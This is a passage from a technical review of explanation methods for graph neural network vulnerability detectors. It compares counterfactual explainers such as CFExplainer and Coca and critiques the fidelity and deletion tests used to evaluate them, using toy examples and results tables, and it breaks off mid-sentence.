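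Explanation size may account for some of this lead. Chen and colleagues tested the other explainers at fixed sparsity levels, but SeeExplainer returns however many groups and edges pass its threshold. This also explains its almost perfect stability result, because they define stability as how little the score varies between sparsity levels, and SeeExplainer ignores the sparsity setting. The result does not show whether a small change to the code would alter the explanation.

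The groups depend only on the graph's shape, so they may not match what the detector uses. SeeExplainer finds both calls in `store` if they fall into one group, because deleting that group lowers the toy detector's score by 1. If they fall into different groups, deleting either group leaves the score at 1, and SeeExplainer misses both calls. In a median ReVeal graph, the first step would create 18 groups of about 18 nodes each. Many groups would probably form around nodes that represent whole blocks of code, so they would be hard to convert into a short list of lines. Chen and colleagues did not test SeeExplainer on code.

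### Experience with code graphs

GNNExplainer has been used on code the longest. Li and colleagues built it into IVDetect, Ganz and colleagues tested it and PGExplainer on three detectors, and Chu and colleagues compared both with SubgraphX on dependence graphs from Big-Vul. These studies used the methods without alignment terms or generated proxy graphs, so they don't show whether those corrections help with code.

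Ganz and colleagues found that PGExplainer, once trained, was faster than GNNExplainer on Devign (an average of 1.2 seconds per graph, compared with 4.0) and on the Java detector (3.1 compared with 8.9). On ReVeal it was slower, at 47 seconds compared with 5, which they attribute to the size of the graphs.

Ganz and colleagues also repeated each experiment five times. For the Java detector, the score for how strongly an explainer concentrates relevance on a few nodes had a standard deviation of 0.14 for PGExplainer and 0.001 for GNNExplainer. A stable score doesn't guarantee that an explainer highlights the same nodes each time, since GNNExplainer could concentrate relevance equally strongly on line 4 in one run and on line 5 in the next.

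Ganz and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities because these methods highlight fewer nodes and give more weight to control and data flow. However, the explanations are short partly because of the size penalty, and a short explanation can still contain the wrong lines.

For all four types of network that Chu and colleagues tested, GNNExplainer's explanations were more likely than PGExplainer's or SubgraphX's to include a line that the repair changed. They suggest that PGExplainer suffered from differences between the training and test functions, and that SubgraphX's removal of nodes didn't suit a task based on edges, but they tested neither suggestion. SubgraphX returns connected subgraphs, so it could also have left out a changed line that was far from the rest of the evidence.

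## Counterfactual explanations

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the detector's verdict. A counterfactual explanation is instead the smallest change to the graph that reverses the verdict. If $\hat{y}(G)$ is the verdict on graph $G$, and $d$ counts the edges that differ between two graphs, the task is to find

$$\min_{\tilde{G}}\; d(\tilde{G}, G) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(\tilde{G}) \neq \hat{y}(G).$$

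The toy detector for `store` computes $f = \min(1, x_4 + x_5)$, so either call to `strcpy` is enough for the verdict "vulnerable", and GNNExplainer can return line 4 alone. The verdict changes only when both calls are removed, so a counterfactual explanation must contain lines 4 and 5. The counterfactual explanation is better for a developer, who has to repair both overflows.

A counterfactual explanation can be worse than a sufficient set when a detector needs several pieces of evidence together. The toy detector for `duplicate` needs the call to `malloc`, the call to `strcpy` and the data-flow edge between them, so removing any one of the three reverses the verdict. A counterfactual explanation can therefore consist of just one of them, and the definition doesn't determine which. A sufficient set has to contain all three.

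*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to networks that classify single nodes. Its method, which only deletes edges, reversed most predictions across three datasets, with fewer than three deletions on average. Results for whole graphs vary much more. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) tested CF-GNNExplainer on 18 datasets. The method reversed the prediction for 90.9% of the graphs in one dataset but only 0.1% in another.

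### Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, turn the two questions into two scores. Let $S_k$ be the highlighted part of graph $G_k$, and let $M$ be the number of graphs explained. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of explanations whose removal changes the verdict, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share that preserve it when nothing else remains:

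$$PN = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G_k - S_k) \neq \hat{y}(G_k)\big], \qquad PS = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_k) = \hat{y}(G_k)\big]$$

Despite their names, both are proportions over many graphs, and a single explanation either passes or fails. A joint causal probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient is much harder to calculate, so *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) maximises a lower bound on it instead.

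Tan and colleagues compared four explainers on molecules whose class depends on a known structure, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. One of them, Gem, trains a separate network to generate explanations. CF², their own method, looks for a set of edges that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. The last two columns show the share of highlighted edges that belong to the structure and the share of the structure that the explainer found.

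| Method | PN | PS | Edges highlighted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| Gem | 83.0% | 76.4% | 15 | 63.1% | 47.1% |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 15.0 | 65.3% | 88.6% |

The `duplicate` problem also occurs in a real network. CF-GNNExplainer can change the network's prediction by breaking the group at a few bonds, so its explanation can leave out the rest of the group.

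### How CFExplainer works

Chu and colleagues brought counterfactual reasoning to code graphs with CFExplainer. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every edge, but it trains the mask to change the verdict. If $A$ is the matrix of edges, $X$ the node features and $\hat{M}$ a matrix of adjustable numbers, the masked graph and the loss are

$$\tilde{A} = A \odot \sigma(\hat{M})$$

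$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, P(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{A}, X) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{BCE}(\tilde{A}, A).$$

The first term, the prediction loss, is the probability that the detector still assigns to its original verdict. The second term, the distance loss, is the binary cross-entropy between the masked and the original edges. For an edge with mask value $m$, it equals $-\log m$, which is zero when the edge is intact and grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero. A higher $\alpha$ favours changing the verdict, and a lower one favours keeping the graph unchanged.

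For each function, CFExplainer starts from random mask values and adjusts them for 800 rounds. It then deletes the eight edges with the lowest values and leaves the node features unchanged. The statements at the ends of the deleted edges form the explanation.

For the toy detector for `store`, suppose again that mask values $m_4$ and $m_5$ multiply the two calls, and average the distance loss over the two edges. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the loss is

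$$0.9\,\min(1, m_4 + m_5) - 0.05\,(\log m_4 + \log m_5).$$

Gradient descent lowers the two values from 0.4 and 0.3 to about 0.06. The score falls to 0.11 and the verdict changes. Unlike GNNExplainer's explanation, this one includes both overflows, whichever call started with the higher value.

The search fails if it starts from 0.8 and 0.7 instead. The detector is saturated there, so the prediction loss has no gradient, and the distance loss pushes both values back up to 1. A counterfactual objective therefore doesn't remove the saturation problem of gradient methods. The search also fails from 0.4 and 0.3 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, because the distance loss is then stronger than the prediction loss.

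Deleting a fixed number of edges also departs from the definition. Eight deletions are more than necessary if one would reverse the verdict, but too few if a function contains nine unsafe calls, each of which is enough to produce the verdict. To offer developers several explanations, Chu and colleagues then search all 255 combinations of the eight edges for those that reverse the verdict. This finds the smallest reversing change among those edges, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the graph.

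CFExplainer uses the detector's weights, although Chu and colleagues describe it as a black-box method, meaning that it only submits code graphs to the detector and reads the probabilities. It keeps the weights fixed, but its gradient descent on the prediction loss requires the derivative of the detector's output with respect to each edge, which is calculated by passing backwards through the network's layers. Someone without the weights could estimate the derivatives by changing one edge at a time, but for a graph of 100 edges, that would take about 80,000 runs of the detector over 800 rounds.

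### CFExplainer on Big-Vul

Chu and colleagues trained four detectors on dependence graphs from Big-Vul: a graph convolutional network (GCN), a gated graph network (GGNN), and two others, GIN and GraphConv, that combine neighbours' vectors in different ways. All four were weak, with accuracies of 71% to 72%. Judging from their precision and recall, about two thirds of the test functions were safe, so a detector that called everything safe would have reached 67%.

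The CFExplainer evaluation covered only vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged. It compared CFExplainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GradCAM, with every explanation limited to eight edges. An explanation counted as correct if it included at least one line that the repair deleted or modified. The line-level F1 score also penalises harmless lines in the explanation. The best of the other methods in the table is GNNExplainer, except on GIN, where it is GNN-LRP.

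| Network | Detection F1 | Correct explanations: CFExplainer | Correct explanations: best rival | Line-level F1: CFExplainer | Line-level F1: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.4% | 61.2% | 59.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| GGNN | 52.5% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| GIN | 55.8% | 60.1% | 54.9% | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| GraphConv | 54.3% | 53.8% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

CFExplainer has a clear lead in correct explanations only on GIN. The percentages for the GCN are consistent with a sample of 276 functions, in which case CFExplainer would lead by six functions on that model.

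For the GCN, Chu and colleagues' headline result is an average improvement of 24.3% in correct explanations. This is the difference between CFExplainer's 61.2% and the 49.3% mean of the six other methods, as a percentage of that mean. PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GradCAM, each at 45% or less, lower the mean. The same calculation against GNNExplainer alone gives an improvement of 3.7%.

CFExplainer may also have had an advantage in tuning. Chu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.9 for the GCN and GraphConv, 0.8 for the GGNN and 0.5 for GIN. They generated explanations only for test functions, so they apparently chose these values on the same functions they used to compare the explainers. They took the rival explainers' settings from earlier studies. CFExplainer's leads are small enough that this difference in tuning could decide which method comes first.

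In a second test, Chu and colleagues removed the highlighted edges and measured PN. CFExplainer did best on all four networks, however many edges were removed. This is good evidence that the edges it highlights matter to the detector, evidence the line-level comparison can't provide. The result is also expected, because CFExplainer's training lowers the same probability by weakening edges. They didn't measure PS, so their results don't show how often CFExplainer highlights only a fragment of the evidence.

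### Coca

Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) change both the detector and the explainer in *Coca*. They argue that explaining a detector that reacts to variable names will only reveal misleading correlations, so they first train the detector to ignore such details.

They use six ways of rewriting a function without changing what it does:

- renaming functions or variables
- swapping the operands of a logical expression
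- swapping two independent statements
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- swapping the two branches of an `if` after negating its condition
- turning a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements

Each function undergoes three of these changes on average. The training then uses contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related examples together and pushes others apart. Let $s(i,a)$ be the similarity of examples $i$ and $a$, which is the dot product of their vectors divided by 0.07, and let $i'$ be the rewritten version of function $i$. For a batch of $N$ examples, the first loss is

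$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\sum_{a \neq i} e^{s(i,a)} - s(i,i')\Big].$$

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$, is low when each function is much more similar to its rewritten version than to the other examples. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, has the same form but treats all examples with the same label as related. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$. Afterwards, Cao and colleagues freeze the graph network and train a classifier on its output.

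This should weaken a shortcut such as the variable name `rc`, since the network has to give `duplicate` nearly the same vector after renaming. It does little to prevent a bias toward long functions, because most of the six rewrites hardly change a function's length.

Coca's explainer takes over the objective of CF². Let $p_{\text{keep}}$ be the probability of "vulnerable" when only the highlighted part remains, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ the probability without it. With two classes, the losses for sufficiency and necessity simplify to

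$$\mathcal{L}_f = \max(0,\; 1.5 - 2p_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \max(0,\; 2p_{\text{rest}} - 0.5).$$

The first is zero once the highlighted part alone scores at least 0.75, and the second once the remainder scores at most 0.25. Coca minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \alpha\mathcal{L}_f + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_c,$$

where $M$ is a mask for edges, $F$ is a mask for node features and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the toy detector for `store`, both losses are zero only if $m_4 + m_5$ is at least 1.75. Each mask value must then be at least 0.75, so both calls appear in the explanation. For the `duplicate` detector, sufficiency requires all three elements. Combining the two conditions thus avoids both the arbitrary choice between calls and the isolated fragment.

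However, the formula as printed needs a weight on its two losses. Together they add at most 1.5, so any explanation with a total mask above 1.5 would do worse than an empty one. Tan and colleagues multiply the losses by a weight between 20 and 1,000. Coca returns explanations of several lines, so its software presumably does something similar.

Cao and colleagues trained Devign, ReVeal and DeepWuKong on 335,671 functions from five datasets. Contrastive training raised the detection F1 score from 32.0% to 35.9% for Devign, from 34.6% to 38.1% for ReVeal and from 27.2% to 32.3% for DeepWuKong. It helped only when it used labels. Versions with purely self-supervised losses did worse than ordinary training.

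The explanations were tested on 10,000 correctly flagged functions from D2A, a dataset that marks the statements leading to each vulnerability. Overlap in the table is the number of statements in both the explanation and the marked set, divided by the number in at least one of them. All four explainers were applied to ReVeal after contrastive training.

| Explainer | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
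|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 23.1% | 47.3% | 17.1% |
| PGExplainer | 26.8% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 39.1% | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| Coca | 49.5% | 58.4% | 45.0% |

As with the molecules, CF-GNNExplainer is more precise than GNNExplainer but finds less of the marked code. Coca's lead over both is much larger than CFExplainer's lead on Big-Vul.

Part of Coca's result comes from its contrastive training. Its explainer reached an overlap of 34.4% with the ordinary ReVeal, and contrastive training added more than ten points. The training also raised the overlap for P2IM, which shortens a program step by step while preserving the detector's verdict, from 28.9% to 36.3%. An improvement with two such different explainers suggests that the training made the detector rely more on the marked statements. Cao and colleagues did not remove the highlighted code to check this, so there is no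 direct evidence that Coca's explanations are faithful.

Three master's students and two security experts also rated Coca's explanations of 50 functions, ten each. In 86% of cases they agreed at least somewhat that the explanation contained enough information, and in 94% that it was concise enough. They saw the correct statements alongside Coca's and had no other explainer to compare, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether Coca would help someone who doesn't yet know where the flaw is.

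### Reversing a verdict and repairing a program

Chu and colleagues argue that the smallest change that reverses the detector's prediction reveals the root cause of the vulnerability and shows developers what to fix. This goes further than claiming that a counterfactual explanation describes the detector accurately.

Two examples make the idea plausible. In the FFmpeg function with the negative block size, the change deletes the data-flow edge from the statement that parses the size to the one that calculates how much to write, which points a developer to the variable that needs a sign check. In a tcpdump function that copies a string without ensuring that it ends with a zero byte, CFExplainer's smallest change likewise pointed to the faulty copy. But these cases are illustrations, and on the GCN nearly four in ten of CFExplainer's explanations included none of the lines that the repair changed.

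A programmer cannot directly delete an edge from a code graph. In `duplicate`, for example, one edge carries `out` from `malloc` on line 3 to `strcpy` on line 4. The closest real program without this edge would never assign the reserved memory to `out`, so `strcpy` would write to an arbitrary address, which is a worse flaw than allocating one byte too few. The correct repair, `strlen(text) + 1`, changes only the content of line 3, which CFExplainer cannot alter, and leaves every edge between statements in place.

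Repairs usually add code. In the vulnerability dataset PrimeVul, Bian and colleagues found that the repaired function was longer than the vulnerable one in 81.1% of training pairs. Deletions cannot add a missing bounds check. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) counts CFExplainer among the methods that only remove edges, and argues that this restriction makes explanations much less informative. *ATEX-CF* (2026) recommends adding edges when deletions fail. For code, adding edges would still not be enough, because a new check also needs a new node.

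De Sanctis and colleagues' method can change node features as well as add edges, and it reversed between 32% and 100% of predictions on the 18 datasets. But a freely adjusted feature vector in a code graph would rarely correspond to any statement.

A change to a graph can also reverse the prediction without removing the property being predicted, because the altered graph may be off-distribution. In one of De Sanctis and colleagues' datasets, a network must distinguish trees from cycles. Deleting edges from a tree can never create a cycle, but CF-GNNExplainer still found a deletion that switched the prediction from "tree" to "cycle". When the researchers plotted graphs by similarity, the altered graph remained among the trees.

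A counterfactual explanation can change very little of a graph and still miss the pattern that determines its class. In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) tested random additions and deletions on four artificial datasets where this pattern is known. This method reversed every verdict with an average of 1.0 to 1.3 edits, but only 24% to 65% of the edits touched the pattern. With CF², which only deletes edges, 59% to 97% of the edits touched the pattern, but only 49% to 79% of the verdicts were reversed.

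The smallest change that reverses a detector's verdict can be the repair only if the repair lowers the detector's score. Bian and colleagues tested this on 433 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, using two detectors that combine a language model with a code property graph. The detectors scored the vulnerable version higher in only about 37% of pairs. In the majority, the correct repair moved the score in the wrong direction, so a different change would be needed to reverse the verdict. CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of pairs correctly on Big-Vul, but 47.8% when the training data contained no repaired versions.

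Chu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector with biased patterns undermines their explainer, and they recommend using the explainer with detectors that perform well. Their four detectors hardly do, with F1 scores of 51% to 56%.

Changing the source code instead of the graph would avoid counterfactuals that match no possible program. *VISION* (2025) trains detectors on functions together with counterfactual versions written as code, and compares which tokens matter in a harmless function and its vulnerable counterpart. A developer can compile such a version and test whether the vulnerability is still there, but can't do this with a graph that has had an edge removed.

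## Deletion tests on vulnerability detectors

Most studies of explainers delete the highlighted nodes or edges from the graph, rather than altering the source code, then run the detector again and record how much its output changes. A test of this kind is used to calculate the probability of necessity, while the probability of sufficiency is calculated by deleting everything except the highlighted part.

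### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

A deletion test can also measure how far the detector's score falls, instead of counting changed verdicts. Let $f(G_k)$ be the score for graph $G_k$, $S_k$ the highlighted set and $N$ the number of graphs. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[f(G_k) - f(G_k - S_k)\big], \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[f(G_k) - f(S_k)\big].$$

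Fidelity+ is the average fall when the highlighted set is removed, so higher is better. Fidelity− is the average fall when only the highlighted set remains, so lower is better. The toy detector for `store` needs at least one of the two calls to `strcpy`, and the one for `duplicate` needs `malloc`, `strcpy` and the edge between them.

| Function | Highlighted | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
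| `store` | line 3, the `if` | 0 | 1 |
| `store` | line 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `store` | lines 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| `duplicate` | the call to `malloc` | 1 | 1 |

Line 4 of `store` gets a perfect Fidelity− because one overflow is enough for the verdict. Only its Fidelity+ of 0 shows that the explanation is incomplete. For `malloc`, Fidelity+ is perfect, and Fidelity− shows that the explanation is incomplete.

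Highlighting all six lines of `store` would also score 1 and 0, so a fair comparison needs explanations of similar size. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025), a survey, defines sparsity as one minus the share of the graph's nodes or edges that the explanation contains. Counted by lines, the sparsity is 0.67 when lines 4 and 5 are highlighted and 0 when the whole function is.

Papers differ in whether they average changes in the detector's score or changes in its verdict. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) and *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) both count changed verdicts. Their Fidelity+ equals the probability of necessity, and their Fidelity− equals one minus the probability of sufficiency. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in score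 from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.3 in the score-based average and 0 in the verdict-based average. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as 0.1 in the score-based average and 1 in the verdict-based average.

The names and signs vary even more. Cheng and colleagues define Fidelity− as one minus the fall, so a higher score is better. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two formulas, so that Fidelity+ keeps the important part and Fidelity− removes it. The SeeExplainer paper combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity− into a single score called "fidelity".

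Research on text calls the removal test "comprehensiveness" and the keep-only test "sufficiency". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines sufficiency as a fall in the score, so a low value is good. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains an intrusion detector, uses "high sufficiency" to mean that the selected features alone can produce the decision. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing numbers from two papers.

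### Twelve explainers on three detectors

Ganz and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on code. They applied nine general-purpose explainers and three graph-specific ones to the detectors Devign, ReVeal and BGNN4VD, and compared them with random node scores. They evaluated the explainers on descriptive accuracy, sparsity, structural robustness, contrastivity, stability and running time. BGNN4VD was trained on Vulas, a collection of security flaws in Java projects.

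Descriptive accuracy is their deletion test. They remove the top-ranked $k$% of nodes from every graph in the test set and measure the detector's accuracy again:

$$DA(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(0) - \mathrm{Acc}(k)$$

$k$ is a percentage because code graphs differ widely in size. Repeating the test for $k$ = 1, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 75 gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the explainer's performance in one number. A larger area means accuracy fell further or sooner.

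| Explainer | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
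| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Integrated gradients scores best on Devign, CAM on ReVeal and SmoothGrad on BGNN4VD. No explainer beats random choice on all three detectors, because only CAM does so on ReVeal, and CAM falls below random choice on BGNN4VD. Tuning doesn't explain the pattern, since Ganz and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise settings to maximise descriptive accuracy on ReVeal, and SmoothGrad still scored only 0.10 there.

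Chance accounts for some of the gaps. On ReVeal, the random baseline scored 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over five runs, so PGExplainer's 0.16 is hardly distinguishable from random. The eight explainers at 0.10 are clearly worse than random.

The area under the curve also gives a lot of weight to deletions too large to matter to a developer. About three fifths of the curve covers deletions of 30% to 75% of the nodes. The median ReVeal graph has 333 nodes, so this range means deleting about 100 to 250 of them, while someone looking for a flaw would want to read a handful of lines.

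Using accuracy raises a further problem for ReVeal. Based on its precision and recall, correctly flagged vulnerable functions make up about 11% of the test set. If deletion made the detector miss all of them, accuracy would fall by 11 points. The random baseline's area of 0.18 corresponds to an average fall of about 24 points, and CAM's 0.29 to about 39. More than half of each fall must therefore come from safe functions that the detector started to flag once nodes were missing. CAM may well have found nodes that matter to ReVeal, but its lead is weak evidence about the explanations of flagged functions, which are the ones a developer would read.

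The Devign results are weaker still. Ganz and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance. Because accuracy was only 56%, they measured the fall in F1 score instead, so the first column of the table isn't comparable with the other two. The F1 score was 69%, but on a balanced test set, calling every function vulnerable would give 67%. An explainer can't find much evidence in a detector that has learned so little, and most of the Devign scores are within 0.03 of random choice. Integrated gradients and CAM stand out, but it is hard to say what they found in this detector.

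### Sparsity, robustness and contrastivity

Ganz and colleagues define sparsity differently from the survey. They rescale the node scores to between −1 and 1, calculate the share of nodes whose score is within $r$ of zero, and take the area under the curve of this share as $r$ grows from 0.05 to 1. The area is large when most nodes have scores near zero and a few stand out. Random scores give an area of about 0.51.

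GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored between 0.73 and 0.83 for conciseness on all three detectors. Several gradient methods were equally concise on Devign, at 0.80, but the general-purpose methods scored only 0.14 to 0.19 on ReVeal. GNN-LRP also scored 0.14 on ReVeal, although it is specific to graphs.

A value of 0.14 is close to the minimum. If every node had the same score, applying the trapezoid rule to the study's six values of $r$ would give about 0.13. On ReVeal, these explainers therefore gave nearly every node a score close to the maximum, and their "top 10%" depended on small differences.

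Structural robustness measures how much of that top 10% stays the same when random edges are deleted. Ganz and colleagues delete each edge with a probability between 0.005 and 0.75 and again report an area. Because this range is about 0.75 wide, the highest possible area is about 0.75, not 1. Two random selections of 10% share about 10% of their nodes, which gives the 0.07 to 0.08 that they report for random choice.

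Integrated gradients was the most robust explainer, scoring 0.71 or 0.72 on every detector. That means about 95% of its top nodes stayed the same on average, even with up to three quarters of the edges gone. GNN-LRP scored only 0.13 on Devign and 0.22 on BGNN4VD, as expected of a method that follows walks along edges.

High robustness isn't necessarily good, since an explainer that always highlighted the first three lines of a function would be perfectly robust. If removing half of a graph's edges changes what the detector relies on, a faithful explanation should change too. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) handles this better by counting only altered graphs that keep the detector's prediction the same and its internal vector for the graph similar.

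Contrastivity compares the types of node that an explainer highlights in vulnerable and in safe functions. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the shares of type $i$ among the top nodes of each class, the distance is

$$\chi^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-y_i)^2}{x_i+y_i}.$$

Suppose 60% of the top nodes in vulnerable functions are calls and 40% are variables, while in safe functions 20% are calls and 80% are variables. The distance is 0.17. An explainer that highlights the same mixture in both classes has a distance of 0.

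Random choice had the highest contrastivity on two of the three detectors, with 0.12 on Devign and 0.40 on ReVeal. GNN-LRP came next, with 0.11 and 0.35. On the third detector, BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad scored 0.30 and random choice 0.18. Random choice picks node types in proportion to how common they are, so its score reflects how much vulnerable and non-vulnerable code differ overall. Most explainers picked similar nodes in both, which obscured this difference.

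Seven explainers, including methods as different as LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad, got nearly the same results on ReVeal on all four measures: 0.10 for descriptive accuracy, 0.71 for robustness, 0.00 for contrastivity and 0.14 or 0.15 for sparsity. Ganz and colleagues observe that explainers with very low contrastivity favour the root nodes of the syntax tree. All seven may therefore have returned much the same nodes from the top of the tree. If ReVeal relies little on those nodes, this would also explain why the seven did worse than random choice.

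The explainers differ less on the remaining two criteria. Only SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP involve randomness. Their descriptive accuracy varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.014, but PGExplainer's sparsity varied a great deal on BGNN4VD. GNN-LRP was the slowest explainer on Devign and BGNN4VD, and PGExplainer was the slowest on ReVeal.

Ganz and colleagues conclude that every explainer falls short on at least two of the six criteria. CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad rank highest when only descriptive accuracy and speed are counted. That ranking rests on four good results, two for CAM and one each for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and two of the four come from the weak Devign model.

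### Five explainers on correctly flagged functions

Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem with safe functions by testing only vulnerable functions that the detector flagged. They applied GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, GradCAM and DeepLIFT to DeepWuKong, IVDetect, ReVeal and Devign, using code from SARD and Big-Vul. The highlighted sets contained one, three, five or seven nodes. For comparison, they averaged the results of five random selections per function.

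Cheng and colleagues set a node's features to zero but leave its edges in place, so a blanked `strcpy` node still receives messages from its neighbours and passes them on. This is a milder deletion than that of Ganz and colleagues, who remove nodes from the graph.

Results varied with both the detector and the dataset. For two kinds of flaw in SARD, poor input validation and memory access outside a buffer, the average falls in the score (Fidelity+) were:

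| Explainer | ReVeal, 1 node | ReVeal, 7 nodes | IVDetect, 1 node | IVDetect, 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| PGExplainer | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

With one node, GNNExplainer ranks last on ReVeal and first by a wide margin on IVDetect. The results on the two detectors differ partly because IVDetect has one node per statement and ReVeal has several, but that can't explain why the order of the explainers changes.

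GNNExplainer's results on IVDetect are also unexpected. Blanking its top statement lowers the score by 0.90, but blanking the next six as well lowers it by only 0.57 in total. Some of those six statements, such as length checks, may have been keeping the score low, or IVDetect may respond erratically to a graph with so many blank nodes. In either case, a study that reported only the top one would give a very different impression of GNNExplainer from a study that reported only the top seven.

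On SARD, Fidelity+ usually grew as more nodes were blanked. On Big-Vul, it sometimes didn't, for example when DeepLIFT explained ReVeal. The difference between datasets can be large, as it was for the three detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens. One of these, SySeVR, was explained with LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's responses to altered inputs. Altering the seven tokens LIME chose lowered SySeVR's score by 0.86 on SARD and 0.22 on Big-Vul, while altering seven random tokens lowered it by 0.13 and 0.01. LIME therefore did better than random choice on both datasets. The fall on Big-Vul may be smaller because SySeVR's evidence there is spread over more than seven tokens.

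Every explainer clearly beat random choice on these sequence detectors, but results on the graph detectors were mixed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how accurately the explainers describe the graph detectors.

The keep-only test was even less informative, because random selection did well on it, as did all the explainers. On Big-Vul, the score hardly changed whether random nodes were blanked or were the only ones kept. A graph detector that still predicts "vulnerable" with nearly all its node features set to zero is probably responding to the shape of the graph or to the blank nodes themselves. Since any small selection passes such a test, Cheng and colleagues concentrate on Fidelity+.

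### Deletion tests in 2025 and 2026

Several recent deletion tests on program graphs concern malware detection, which judges whether a whole program is hostile. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) runs the tests on a simplified control-flow graph and on a finer graph of assembly code. The highlighted parts were sufficient in both graphs. They were also necessary in the control-flow graph, but removing anything from the assembly graph made it extremely difficult to change the verdict. The same happens with line 4 in `store`, where the rest of the function still contains enough evidence. Fidelity+ can therefore be low because the evidence is redundant, even if the explainer picked nodes that matter.

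*PROVEX* reports deletions one edge at a time, in a graph of events between programs, files and network addresses. Removing the edge on which a web server starts a command shell lowered the anomaly score by 78% and ended the alert. Removing a low-ranked edge, a routine write to a log, lowered the score by 3%. Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked edges is a useful check, but an explainer can pass it and still rank the important edges in the wrong order.

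Random selection is also hard to beat outside security. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested eight kinds of graph model on eight node classification datasets. It ranked the edges by their gradients and compared the top 10% with the same number of random edges. In only a few of the models, the gradients consistently picked edges that were more important than the random ones. Because the explainer was the same for every model, this supports the finding on vulnerability detectors that an explainer's result on one network is a poor guide to its result on another.

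Two recent systems for explaining vulnerability detectors build deletion into the explainer rather than using it as a separate test. One of them, *VISION*, shows developers which nodes a Devign model needs to make a correct prediction. It adds nodes in order of importance until the prediction is correct, and removes them in the same order until it no longer is.

Atashin, Tork Ladani and Sharbaf (2025), in *Learning to Locate*, apply a keep-only test to paths through the code. Their system, VulPathFinder, first predicts the statements where a flaw could take effect and traces the code that leads to each of them. If $p_G$ is the detector's probability for the whole graph and $p_g$ its probability for one path alone, the path's score is

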